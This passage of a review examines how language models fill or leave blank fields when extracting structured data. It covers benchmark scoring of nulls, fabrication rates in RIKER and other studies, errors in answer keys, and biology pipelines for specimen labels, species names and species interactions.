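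The study counts the instruction as a failure, partly because precision on family-only pages stayed at 48–65%. That judgment is too harsh for extraction. The instruction lost 6.3 points of stated values but avoided about 15 points of unsupported ones, so by the break-even formula it reduces total errors when more than about 30% of fields should be blank. In the original survey, the text lacked the exact disease for 77.5% of the facts, so the instruction would reduce total errors on a similar collection.

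A similar instruction worked much better in the pilot reported in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026). Two models answered three-part questions, on topics such as visa rules, from notes that often covered only one or two of the parts. One added sentence told them to answer only from the notes and to say if a part was missing. Unsupported claims about missing parts fell from 71% to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 90% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The notes mostly omitted those parts entirely rather than covering them in vaguer terms, and the models could explain a gap in their own words.

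The errors that remained in the pilot resemble the genus problem more closely. The models turned loose statements into definite ones, for example by answering that the required English score "is 6.5" when the notes said that most programmes require 6.5. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, flagged added claims in 2% and 8% of the parts that the notes covered, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged them in 17% and 19% for the same answers. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person.

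### Looking up the missing detail

An ontology is a reference database that arranges terms from broad to narrow. If a page says "pneumonia", software can look up the kinds of pneumonia and choose between them. Rayeed and colleagues tested this on 410 facts for which the text named only a disease group, using an ontology called MONDO. The lookup has three steps:

1. Find the group on the page that answers the question.
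2. List the diseases up to two levels below it.
3. Choose one disease from the list.

When the researchers supplied the right group, the second step produced a list with a median of 14 diseases, and the list contained the correct answer 98.5% of the time.

Finding the right group is much harder, because an article about a drug also mentions side effects, warnings and other uses. The typical article named five disease groups. When software combined all of them, the list exceeded the limit of 64 diseases for 209 of the 410 facts, and only 19.8% of all the facts had a usable list that contained the answer. Asking Qwen2.5 7B to pick one group raised this to 30.0%.

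The final score is more lenient and accepts any disease that the database lists for the drug. On that basis, the losses add up as follows:

| Stage | Share of the 410 facts |
|---|---|
| A group shown to the model contains a correct disease | 64.6% |
| The model picks such a group | 44.9% |
| The disease chosen from it is correct | 26.8% |

The best method for the last step was to choose the disease with the most research abstracts, ignoring the drug. Given the right group, this method was correct 46.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for Qwen. For moxifloxacin, a method based on evidence in the literature picked Legionnaires' disease, which again counted as wrong under the answer key.

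A dataset built this way would contain too many common diseases, since the method always favours the best-studied member of a group, and the text would still not support the chosen value. The list of candidates is easier to defend because anyone can trace it to the word in the text and a named ontology. Rayeed and colleagues recommend returning the whole list unless one candidate clearly leads.

### Free-text answers and stronger models

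The multiple-choice format prevented the models from answering with the broad term. In a smaller test without options, with 40 questions for each kind of page, no model named the exact disease from a family-only page, and 17.5–45.0% of the answers gave the group, such as "acute myeloid leukemia" when the correct answer was a genetic subtype. The study presents this as another form of the same failure. In extraction, though, the group name is a copied value that the text supports, and the main problem is a column that mixes broad and narrow terms. The models also named the right disease on only 20–25% of the pages that stated it, so they may have been too weak at free-text answers for the test to show much.

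The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the best models of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a repeat with stronger ones. The nearest test is *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 30 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus. One category of question asks for a different level of detail from the one in the text, such as a city's average income when the text gives two people's salaries. Muhamed and colleagues call this category "nearly unsolvable". But a refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason, and many models gave missing information as the reason. The benchmark would score that as an error, although it would be a correct null in extraction.

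*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each question was paired with a text that answered it and a minimally edited version that didn't. When the text was insufficient, Llama 3.3 70B still answered 32.6% of the questions and Gemma 4 31B answered 23.0%. Letting a model reason first had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate from 32.1% to 17.3% for Qwen3.5 9B but raised it from 27.9% to 56.6% for Qwen3.6 27B. The edits removed key information rather than specifically substituting a broader category, so these figures suggest only that size and reasoning alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

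### Answering at the level the text supports

A model can give a less specific answer instead of guessing or returning null. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) describes a system that keeps each claim, replaces it with a broader version, or leaves it out. According to *Granuscore* (2026), models tend to stick to the level of detail that the question implies, even when they are unsure. A field named "species" might similarly lead a model to name a species when it is unsure.

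Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, show that less specific answers can be much more accurate. Ministral 3 3B gave correct dates of birth and death 38.4% of the time, but shortening its answers to the year raised this to 74.5%. Prompting models for the most specific reliable answer worked less well. It raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on places of birth and death from 59.5% to 65.4% but lowered Ministral's from 44.1% to 36.6%. Extra training gave the three smaller models a better balance of accuracy and detail, but the benefit for Gemma was mixed.

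These questions tested stored knowledge, so the models had to choose a level of detail at which they could answer correctly. In extraction, the text determines the level of detail, and the schema can include fields to record it. One field could hold the name as written and another its rank, so the entries for the butterfly's food plant would be "Antennaria" and "genus". A separate species field could then stay null without losing information from the text.

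## Benchmarks that score blank fields

A benchmark can measure unsupported values only if its makers know which fields the documents leave blank and penalize a model for filling them. Many extraction benchmarks have few or no such fields. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) uses 995 emails on subjects such as sick leave and equipment loans, each meant to contain every value in the answer key. A model can misread or miss those values, but it has little opportunity to invent one. A few emails may still have gaps, since the schema for equipment loans has a field for the borrower's ID and the sample email gives only a name.

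*The Structured Output Benchmark*, from April 2026, has the same limit because its makers built it around answers that are present in the text. Its scoring would also penalize unsupported values inconsistently. The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of values in the answer key that the model reproduces exactly, so an extra value doesn't lower it. But a text record scores zero if the overlap between the model's fields and the key's has an F1 score below 0.95. A model that returns all *n* values in the key plus one invented list entry gets an F1 score of 2*n*/(2*n* + 1), which reaches 0.95 only when *n* is at least 10. The invented entry therefore reduces the score to zero if the key has fewer than ten values, and otherwise has no effect.

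### Two benchmarks named ExtractBench

Ferguson and colleagues published the first *ExtractBench* in February 2026. In July, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues at LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software, gave the same name to an unrelated benchmark.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 35 (2,076 pages) | 370 (4,869 pages) |
| Instruction for missing values | none | use null |
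| Absent key | distinct from null | same as null |
| Filled blank field | a hallucination | a miss in both precision and recall |
| Stated field left out | an omission | a miss in both precision and recall |
| Who judges free text | a language model | fixed matching rules |

The earlier example has 70 stated fields and 30 blank ones. Under the February rules, its output contains 9 hallucinations (30% of the blank fields) and 4 omissions (about 6% of the stated fields).

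The July rules count every single-value field in both precision and recall, and give a correct null the same credit as a correct value. The example has 66 correct values and 21 correct nulls, so precision and recall are both 87%, instead of 88% and 94%.

Under this convention a faithful null never lowers a model's score, but the score no longer shows which kind of error the model makes. A model that left 9 stated fields empty and filled 4 blank ones would also get 87%, but its fabrication rate would be 13% instead of 30%.

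The July score also still depends on how many fields are blank. With *b*, *f* and *o* again as the share of blank fields, the fabrication rate and the omission rate, and no other errors,

score = (1 − *b*)(1 − *o*) + *b*(1 − *f*).

Here is the same model on fuller and sparser documents, next to one that returns null for everything:

| Share of fields blank | Usual precision | July score | July score for all nulls |
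|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 92% | 10% |
| 30% | 88% | 87% | 30% |
| 70% | 57% | 77% | 70% |

In the Portuguese coronary reports, 86.4% of the fields were blank, so a program could score 86.4% by leaving every field blank without reading the documents. Benchmarks that give credit for blank fields should report this baseline alongside their scores.

Lists of records are scored differently. An extra record lowers only precision, a missing record lowers only recall, and a correctly empty list earns no credit. A gap between precision and recall therefore comes from lists. On documents longer than 50 pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 26.5%, because it dropped many records.

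Checkboxes on scanned forms are another exception. The July answer key has "false" for a box without a mark, even if that copy of the form doesn't include the box. The scorer also accepts null for some fields. This is reasonable for scoring, but the key doesn't show whether an applicant left a box empty or never saw it.

Two other studies use rules closer to ordinary precision and recall. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves a field out of both measures if the answer key and the output are both empty, which gives 88% precision and 94% recall for the example. One of its tests also looks up unmatched values in a second reference database and doesn't count confirmed values as hallucinations. Under that rule, "Myrtaceae" would probably be accepted as extra knowledge, although the specimen note doesn't support it.

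*Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), a case study on research into growing crops together, scores wrong values separately from unsupported ones. Its "factual rate" is the share of cells filled by the model for which the key also has a value, and its "completeness rate" is the share of filled cells in the key that the model also filled. Entering 1978 instead of 1987 lowers neither rate, because a separate similarity score covers such errors. However, the factual rate for the example is 88%, so, like precision, it does not reveal the 30% fabrication rate.

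### Results by model

None of the four benchmarks in this table reports a separate figure for blank fields. Their measures also differ too much to compare across rows.

| Benchmark | Measure | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| *ExtractBench*, February 2026 | fields passed | Gemini 3 Flash 6.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 5.5%, GPT-5.2 5.2%, GPT-5 4.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% |
| *LLMStructBench*, February 2026 | combined score out of 1 | GPT-4o 0.74, Gemma 3 27B 0.74, Llama 3.1 70B 0.73 |
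| *The Structured Output Benchmark*, April 2026 | exact values, text only | GLM-4.7 83.0%, Qwen3.5-35B 82.8%, GPT-5.4 82.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80.9% |
| *ExtractBench*, July 2026 | F1 score | LlamaExtract Agentic Plus 95.6%, Codex with GPT-5.5 93.6%, Qwen3.6 35B 87.3%, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 87.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 79.8% |

The February pass rates are low mainly because an invalid record scored zero on every field. No model returned a valid record for the company financial report schema, which has 369 fields and accounts for 84% of the field checks. Within valid records, 72.9% of fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues published only validity and pass rates, without separate counts of hallucinations and omissions.

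They also repeated the test with each provider's constrained decoding, and the share of valid records fell from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected some schemas, including the one for résumés. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that when the schema is only in the prompt, a model that runs into difficulty can skip a field or return null, whereas constrained decoding forces it to produce every required field. They did not test this explanation.

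In the July results, the scores for dense documents come closest to a measure of how systems handle blank fields, because Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues describe inventing values for blanks as the typical failure on such documents. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 95.4%, Qwen3.6 35B 93.1%, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 82.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 80.5%. But these scores also reflect misread handwriting and documents for which a system returned nothing. Gemini returned nothing for any of the 35 documents whose schemas have more than 150 fields, and Claude Code failed on 31 of them. Each failure scored zero, so the low scores of these two systems are not good evidence of fabrication.

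The July benchmark contains the data needed to measure how often a model fills in blank fields. Its human reviewers checked 16,534 entries on regulatory and tax forms and marked the location of 13,867 values. Most of the other 2,667 entries are fields that the form leaves blank. LlamaIndex has released the dataset and the scoring code, so anyone could run a model on those forms and count how many of the blanks it fills. An outside team would be a better choice, because LlamaIndex's own product came first in its ranking.

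*The Structured Output Benchmark* gives examples of unsupported values but doesn't count them. One model returned "American country music artist" where the text had only "country music artist". Another changed a target market's age range from 15–35 to 25–35. Exact matching scores these the same as harmless rewording, such as "First of December" for "December 1st", so even the top score of 83.0% counts both kinds as errors. The makers' own model, Interfaze-Beta, was among the 21 tested.

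Tenckhoff and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on missing keys. They compared five ways of asking for JSON, and this table gives the totals for two of them across all models:

| Schema | Perfect records | Wrong or extra values | Missing keys or values | Failed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| In the prompt and enforced | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

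Enforcement cut missing keys and values by 59% and raised wrong or extra values by 46%. Some of that increase is an artefact, because a failed record contains no values that could be wrong. But DeepSeek-R1 14B had almost no failed records with or without enforcement, and its perfect records still fell from 433 to 364. GPT-4o's imperfect records rose from 473 to 555.

In these emails, a missing key was always an error. When a document doesn't contain a value, omitting the key could be correct, and the same pressure to fill every key would then produce unsupported values. That outcome is plausible given the study's results, but confirming it would require testing documents with missing values.

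### Grounding and fabrication in RIKER

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the first paper on the RIKER test method, describes filling a database with facts about a simulated world and then generating documents from it. The test's makers therefore know which facts the documents contain and which they lack, without anyone having to annotate the documents.

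In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026), Roig used the method to test 35 open-weight models. "Grounding" is the share of correct answers to questions about facts stated in a single document. "Fabrication" is the error rate on questions that have no answer. Some of these questions are about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, and others are about optional fields that a particular document lacks. The second kind is almost the same as a blank field in extraction, but Roig reports only one rate for both kinds.

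These are results for some of the models with about 32,000 tokens of documents:

| Model | Grounding | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.2% | 5.1% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding stated facts, but Llama fabricated answers nearly fifteen times as often. A benchmark without unanswerable questions would have given them similar scores. The median model fabricated answers about a quarter of the time, and model family predicted the fabrication rate better than model size did.

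The pairs in the table support Roig's conclusion that grounding and resistance to fabrication are distinct, but the correlation between them is stronger than Roig's "weakly correlated" suggests. Across all 35 models in Roig's main table, the correlation between grounding and fabrication is about −0.7, and every model with a fabrication rate below 10% had a grounding score above 91%. So a model that is bad at finding facts will probably also fabricate a lot, but a model that is good at finding them may still do so.

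Fabrication rates rose with input length for most models, but by very different amounts. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7.0% at 32,000 tokens to 13.8% at 128,000 and 69.5% at 200,000. Over the same lengths, Qwen3 Next 80B's rate rose from 7.0% to 8.0% and then to 10.3%, the lowest of any model at 200,000 tokens. A team that extracts data from long reports therefore can't rely on a rate measured on short ones.

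Developers often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero in the hope of more factual answers. A temperature of zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in only 42 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. The figures above use whichever temperature was best for each model and measure, so they slightly overstate the models' performance.

RIKER also used questions instead of a schema with required fields, which may matter more than any of these settings. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers to 40% of RIKER's unanswerable questions at the shortest length, but it fabricated values in every trial when Usman's *PhantomFill* test forced it to fill in a form.

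### Errors in the answer key

All these scores depend on a correct answer key. Goh and Mueller (2025) argue in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* that the keys are often wrong. They checked public benchmarks with Cleanlab's error-detection software and report wrong and inconsistent answers in every one they examined, including sets of financial news, lease contracts and texts containing personal information. Cleanlab sells that software and published the article, which gives examples but no error rates. The article is a good reason to check an answer key, but it doesn't show how much the errors distort published scores.

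Other benchmark makers have found errors in their own answer keys. Samples from the text part of *The Structured Output Benchmark* suggested that about 3% of records still had errors after review. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark of extraction from forms, has 91 documents (5% of the total) on which none of 18 models that read the page images got a perfect score. The paper attributes this mostly to errors in the key.

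An error in the answer key especially distorts the scoring of blank fields, because a correct null can be counted as an omission. Suppose the person writing the key for the specimen note knows some botany and enters "Myrtaceae" as the family, though the note doesn't state it. The scorer then penalizes a model that follows the text and returns null, and gives a point to one that adds the family from stored knowledge.

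The effect can reverse a ranking. A model that handles the 100-field example perfectly fills the 70 stated fields and leaves the other 30 null. If the annotators filled 5 of those blanks from their own knowledge, the model would appear to have an omission rate of 6.7% (5 out of 75) and would score 95% under the July rules. A second model that also guessed those five values would score 100%.

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues built part of their key in a way that allows this error. For real business documents, they ran several extraction systems from different model families and provisionally accepted any value on which all of them agreed, including null. People then reviewed only the disputed cells. Requiring agreement is a good way to filter out one model's odd guess, but not knowledge that all the models share. If every system entered "Myrtaceae", the key would contain it too. The scanned forms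 are better protected because a person checked each field, and the generated lists have exact keys, as in RIKER.

Goh and Mueller released four datasets with answers they consider more reliable and tested five models on them, again without reporting separate figures for blanks. The personal-information dataset has 56 possible categories. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got 97.9% of its fields right, but got only 46% and 44% of whole records right, respectively. If a text contained five of the 56 categories and the scorer credited correct blanks, an empty record would get 91% of the fields right.

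On the insurance claims, all five models scored between 75.0% and 77.5%. The range may be this narrow because the same fields are hard for every model, or because the answer key still contains errors. Comparing the models' wrong answers would help distinguish the two, since several models giving the same "wrong" answer would suggest an error in the key.

A 3% error rate in the answer key hardly affects a comparison between models that score 70% and 80%. But if the best models fill only 1% or 2% of blank fields, most of the apparent fabrications could be mistakes in the key. Generated documents avoid this problem, but their templates either print a field or leave it out, whereas a real document may give only part of a value, such as the genus without the species.

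### Models tested so far

The newest models in these benchmarks are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues ran in June and July 2026. None of the results cover the models leading the field at the end of the year.

Even less has been published on blank fields. Roig ran the RIKER tests around the end of 2025 and included no closed models, so they provide no fabrication rates for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google Gemini models. The best available figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are Usman's, which come from invented documents that contained no relevant information. Nobody appears to have published a fabrication rate for either model on real documents with some fields filled and others blank.

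## Extraction pipelines in biology: inferred classification and abbreviated species names

Biologists have run language models on real labels and papers, many of which omit requested information. Missing values are also unusually easy to infer in biology, because a species name contains its genus, each genus belongs to one family and each family to one order, and most localities lie in a single country. A model that reads "Eucalyptus alba" can fill several more columns with true but unsupported values.

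### Classifications from memory

Kang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *BIOSPARK*, measured how accurately GPT-4 infers an organism's classification from its name. Their software, which suggests engineering ideas from nature, needed the classification of each organism it used. GPT-4's answers for 90 organisms matched Wikipedia on every domain, kingdom, phylum and class, and on 96.7% of orders, 94.4% of families and 98.9% of genera.

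Most of the 90 were familiar animals such as the giraffe and the ostrich, so accuracy would probably be lower for obscure beetles. Even so, a reviewer who checks only whether inferred families are correct will approve nearly all of them.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both put the naked mole-rat in the family Bathyergidae, although taxonomists had moved it to Heterocephalidae. For "hummingbird", the name of a whole family of birds, GPT-4 appropriately answered "various", whereas GPT-3.5 gave the single genus *Archilochus*.

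### Inferred places on specimen labels

The program SpeciMate extracts data from photographs of museum specimens. In its usual workflow, software reads the text on the label, a language model sorts the text into fields, and a curator checks the record beside the image. In *SpeciMate*, Stenhouse and Thrall (2025) give a sample prompt for herbarium sheets, which are pressed plants mounted with their labels. The prompt includes a warning that the machine-read text may contain errors and an instruction to "use all your knowledge" to correct them. It also includes instructions to calculate the latitude and longitude from the location if necessary, and to leave a field empty if the text doesn't contain the value.

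A reader could reconcile these instructions by using knowledge only to make corrections and supply coordinates, leaving every other gap empty. The prompt doesn't explain this, though, and corrections can be hard to tell from additions. On one label, the software misread a botanist's name as "A.D. Poulan", and the model correctly changed it to "Poulsen, A.D.". A strict explicit-only rule would have kept the misreading, because the correct name was supported by the label but not by the machine-read text.

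The same label comes from a plant that R. D. Hoogland collected in New Guinea in 1954, near a village on the north coast of the Cape Vogel Peninsula. The label has no coordinates, but the record gives 10.3167° south and 150.3333° east. The peninsula lies at about 9.7° south, so the point is more than 50 km off, though its four decimal places suggest much greater accuracy. The label also gives only the plant's genus, *Amomum*, but here the model entered "Amomum" in the species field without choosing a species.

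SpeciMate's prompt does require the model to enter "AI" in the field for the geocoding method if it calculates the coordinates. This is close to what Groom and colleagues recommend for inferred dates. The New Guinea record has the tag, but so does a record from Victoria, Australia, whose label has the latitude and longitude in faint pencil. The model may have treated converting them to decimals as a calculation. A curator who relied on the tag would distrust coordinates that somebody had written on the sheet. The tag also covers only coordinates, so an inferred country or state looks the same as a copied one.

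Stenhouse and Thrall report that models occasionally entered values with no basis at all, such as "John Doe" as the collector or one wrong value repeated across several specimens. They describe such errors as very infrequent with good models and usually easy to spot, but give no rate. "John Doe" is an obvious placeholder, but a curator would be less likely to notice "María Ortiz" on the specimen note from M. Ortiz.

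Stenhouse and Thrall make a reasonable case for allowing inference. Models can often work out a country from a locality, or a family from a species name, and someone would otherwise have to add these values later. Even rough coordinates give a curator a starting point on the map, which the curator can then move in SpeciMate. This case depends on the curator checking the record and knowing which values to check. An origin tag for every inferred field would help with both and add only a few columns.

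Location errors can have large effects when the data are used outside the museum. *ARETE* (Branco, Benedek and colleagues, 2025) presents software that extracts species' locations from scientific papers. Conservationists use these locations to calculate a species' extent of occurrence, the area of the smallest convex polygon that encloses them all. For 22 spider species, the extracted data increased this area by an average of about 1,950 times compared with GBIF's records. For nine of them, the increase was large enough to change their threat category under one of the standard criteria.

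Many of the new places may be real, since GBIF has few records of most spiders. But the polygon depends on its outermost points, so one wrong place can make it much larger. When Branco and colleagues checked the results for 50 species by hand, precision was 84.0%, so about one in six extracted records was wrong. They consider false records worse than missed ones, because an overestimated range could lead governments to protect a species less.

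*HERBIOME* (Abbad, Ariouat and colleagues, 2026), a newer herbarium pipeline, has the opposite policy to SpeciMate, with missing fields left as empty strings "rather than inferred". On 450 French specimens, the better of two versions got 54.1% of genera right but only 40.7% of families. Abbad and colleagues attribute the weak results for names mainly to misread Latin. Software could look up the family of every correctly read genus in a database and record that it came from there. Abbad and colleagues didn't compare their rule with a version that allowed inference, so the results don't show how many errors the rule prevented or how many correct values it left out.

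### Missed and misplaced values on herbarium labels

*Ensemble automated approaches for producing high‐quality herbarium digital records* (Guralnick, LaFrance and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a program built from hand-written rules, and with a combination of the two, on 100 typewritten herbarium labels from the United States. The study scored eight important fields, including the collector, date, country and scientific name.

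| Method | Commission errors | Omission errors | Records with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 92 | 37% |
| Hand-written rules | 93 | 100 | 15% |
| Combination | 22 | 46 | 50% |

GPT-4 omitted at least 11.5% of the values stated, since it made 92 omissions and the 100 labels can state at most 800 of these values. Filling GPT-4's gaps with values from the other program halved the omissions but added 15 commission errors.

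Guralnick and colleagues define a commission error as extra content that belongs in another field, such as a road number entered as the collector's number. If a label didn't state a value, they marked the field as not applicable. If GPT-4 added a country that wasn't on the label, they didn't count it as an error unless it was clearly wrong. The 7 commission errors therefore don't show how many values were unsupported.

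GPT-4 also invented field names. The prompt specified Darwin Core, a standard set of fields for specimen data, but didn't list the fields. Across 2,128 labels, 265 of the 420 field names GPT-4 used were not in the standard, although they accounted for only 4.6% of the extracted values. Providing a schema with the allowed field names would largely prevent this.

### Absent measurements and traits

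In 2024, an instruction to mark missing values could fail almost completely. In *Testing the reliability of an AI-based large language model*, Gougherty and Clipp (2024) gave text-bison-001, an early Google model, 100 short reports of plant diseases found on new hosts or in new regions. The prompt asked for several values, including incidence (the percentage of host plants infected), and told the model to use NA for any information missing from a report.

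For 53 of the 100 reports, the model entered an incidence of 100% when the report stated no incidence. Some reports covered several hosts or places and so produced more than one row. Across all rows, the model filled 95 of the 105 cells that should have been NA, a fabrication rate of about 90%, but it matched 25 of the 26 incidence values that the human reviewer found in the reports.

The model also supplied coordinates for 70 places that had none in the reports. All but one fell in the right country, though three were in water. Gougherty and Clipp hadn't expected this, but said it added significant value to the data. The model didn't follow the NA instruction in either column, but they saw this as a benefit for the coordinates and a fault in the other column, mainly because the coordinates were roughly right.

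Schmidt-Lebuhn and Knerr (2025) got much better results with GPT-4o in *Large Language Models can extract morphological data from taxonomic descriptions*. They extracted 51 traits, such as leaf length and flower colour, from 1,121 descriptions of Australian plants in the daisy family. In the prompt, they told the model not to skip any trait and to use "null" for missing information. About half the cells in the finished table were empty.

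A manual check of 109 descriptions covered 5,559 cells. The model had guessed or invented the values in 7 of the 2,921 filled cells, and 32 of the 2,638 empty cells should have been filled. The omission rate was therefore about 1.1%, and the fabrication rate appeared to be about 0.3%.

The fabrication rate could be higher, because another 107 filled cells held a value that belonged to a different trait. For example, the model confused the small leaf-like bracts around a flower head with the whole ring of bracts. If the text gave no value for any of those 107 traits, the fabrication rate would be about 4.2%. The study doesn't report how many of the traits had no value in the text.

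All 7 invented values were colours or yes-or-no answers, and none appeared in the 1,292 filled measurement cells. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but they fit Usman's finding that a model is more likely to invent an answer when it can choose from a short list.

A repeat of the same 109 descriptions with the same model and prompt makes these low rates look less secure. Combining the published totals for both runs gives this breakdown:

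| | Filled in second run | Empty in second run |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in first run | 2,651 | 270 |
| Empty in first run | 263 | 2,375 |

The second run filled 263 cells that the first had left empty. The manual check had found values in the text for only 32 of the first run's empty cells, so by the same standard at least 231 of the new values were unsupported. That would put the second run's fabrication rate above 8%.

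The second run may have been worse, or the standard for judging answers may have been loose. If a description never mentions wings on the fruit, for example, a botanist might accept either "null" or "no" for whether the fruit is winged. Schmidt-Lebuhn and Knerr didn't check the second run against the descriptions, so the figures don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a fabrication rate from one run may not hold for the next.

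They also tried OpenChat, a small open model, on the same descriptions. Instead of "null", it often wrote "Not specified", "N/A", "Not mentioned" or a dash, and it skipped traits in 40 of the 109 descriptions. Because the software identified each trait by its place in the list, a skipped trait would move every later value to the wrong column.

### Abbreviated genus names

By convention, biologists write a genus in full the first time and abbreviate it afterwards. If a paper introduces *Eucalyptus alba* and then mentions "E. alba", the paper supports the full name. But many pipelines split documents into pieces, and the piece with the abbreviation may not include the full name. The model then has to leave the name abbreviated or expand it from stored knowledge. Even a common abbreviation can be ambiguous. "E. coli" nearly always means the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, but a paper on gut parasites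 might use it for the amoeba *Entamoeba coli*.

The best evidence on what models do comes from Teich, Escobari and Rehbein's *Utilizing large language models to construct a dataset of Württemberg's 19th-century fauna* (2026). They used official descriptions, published between 1824 and 1886, of the districts of Württemberg, a former kingdom in southern Germany. They split the chapters on animals into overlapping pieces of 200 tokens. Three models then listed every animal in each piece, with its German name and, if the text gave one, its scientific name.

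All three tended to spell out abbreviated scientific names and modernise old German spellings, so Teich and colleagues scored the names twice. The strict method required an exact match with the text. The lenient method allowed small spelling differences and accepted a scientific name if either the model or the human annotator had abbreviated its first part.

| Model | Precision, strict | Precision, lenient |
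|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 82.3% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 82.3% | 93.5% |

For each model, about 11% of the extracted names matched only under the lenient method. That figure includes modernised spellings as well as expanded abbreviations, and the study doesn't separate them.

Teich and colleagues consider the lenient scores more appropriate, which is fair if the aim is to identify the animals the text mentions. But the lenient method can't detect a wrong expansion. If the text had "E. alba", it would accept "Eucalyptus alba", "Eclipta alba" or "Egretta alba". No published study seems to have measured how often models expand a genus wrongly, or whether telling them not to expand it works. A simple test would take papers that give the full name once, remove that mention, and compare the model's expansions with the removed name, both with and without an instruction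 not to expand names.

Evidence on instructions to copy wording exactly is limited. The prompt for *ARETE* tells the model to give locations as they appear in the text. Branco and colleagues report that GPT did not attempt this unless told to, and had trouble with it even then, but they give no figures.

A prompt can also encourage unsupported values. Gougherty and Clipp told their model to use scientific names whenever possible. One report used only the name "Alder yellows phytoplasma", a bacterial disease of alder trees, and the model returned "Candidatus Phytoplasma alni". They couldn't find that name in the report or elsewhere in the literature. It follows the pattern of real names such as "Candidatus Phytoplasma ulmi", for a disease of elms, which may be how the model arrived at it.

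Expanding abbreviated species names is safer as a separate step that uses a reference database. This step is part of entity linking, the matching of extracted names to database entries. Teich and colleagues first looked up each name in GBIF and asked a model for the modern scientific name only if the lookup failed. They tested the method on 300 names but left 27 out of the scores because an expert couldn't identify them with certainty.

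| Method | Names given an answer | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Database only | 60.9% | 92.0% |
| Database, then Gemma 2 | 100% | 77.0% |
| Database, then GPT-4o | 100% | 80.7% |
| Database, then Llama 3.1 | 100% | 83.0% |

The models never declined to answer. From these figures, Llama was correct on roughly 69% of the names missing from the database, and Gemma on about 54%. The 27 names that the expert could not identify are the closest this test has to blank fields, since the right answer for them was probably null. Leaving them out makes the combined method look better than it would be in use.

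Most of the wrong answers were taxonomically close to the right ones. With Llama, the combined method got 98.1% of orders, 92.5% of families and 88.9% of genera right. In one case it linked the bean goose to the greylag goose, which belongs to the same genus. That error would do little harm in a count of bird families, but it would put the wrong species on a distribution map. Teich and colleagues published a second version of the dataset that uses only the database lookup, for people who need higher precision and can accept more gaps.

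### Species interactions from 545,967 paragraphs

*A Scalable Workflow for Extracting Species Interactions From Ecological Literature* (Keck, Broadbent and Altermatt, 2026) describes by far the largest of these pipelines, built to record which species eat, infect, compete with or help each other. It started with 99,555 open-access ecology papers and kept only paragraphs that contained at least two organism names and one of 43 interaction keywords. That left 545,967 paragraphs from 83,910 papers.

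GPT-4o processed each paragraph separately and returned a table with the two species, the word used in the paragraph for their interaction, and a category such as predation or parasitism. The prompt contained one worked example and an instruction not to assume prior knowledge about the organisms. The whole run cost about $582.

The model produced 649,319 records, and many of the "species" in them were not organisms. Keck and colleagues used entity linking to remove these, by matching every name to a taxonomic database run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. They checked a sample of 1,000 names. The software linked 593, and 98.3% of the links were correct. The remaining 407 names failed for these reasons:

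| Reason | Example | Share of unlinked names |
|---|---|---|
| Not an organism (a gene, an environment or a process, for example) | Glucan | 63.1% |
| Ambiguous or very broad name | Algal grazer populations | 12.3% |
| Extra words that software couldn't safely remove | Small bullfrog tadpoles | 7.9% |
| Common name, or noun derived from Latin | Coleopteran | 5.4% |
| Spelling error in the paper | *Chenolibia testudinaria* | 5.4% |
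| Missing from the database | *Neobiscutum* | 3.9% |
| Other | | 2.0% |

Glucan is a carbohydrate. A paragraph may well describe a fungus's glucan acting on another organism, in which case the model copied a word from the text into the wrong kind of field. Linking works well against such errors, but it also removes some supported values, such as "bullfrog tadpole", which is an animal, and "coleopteran", which means a beetle.

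Linking can't detect a species that the model added from stored knowledge, because the name would be in the database. If a paragraph mentioned only "an aphid" and the model named the pea aphid, the name would still link. The instruction about prior knowledge was meant to prevent this type of error.

Keck and colleagues removed another 4,272 records as probable copies because they exactly matched the worked example in the prompt. This check would have missed records with only one species copied from the example. Invented species names in the example would have made these partial copies easy to find, much as impossible measurements did in the coronary study.

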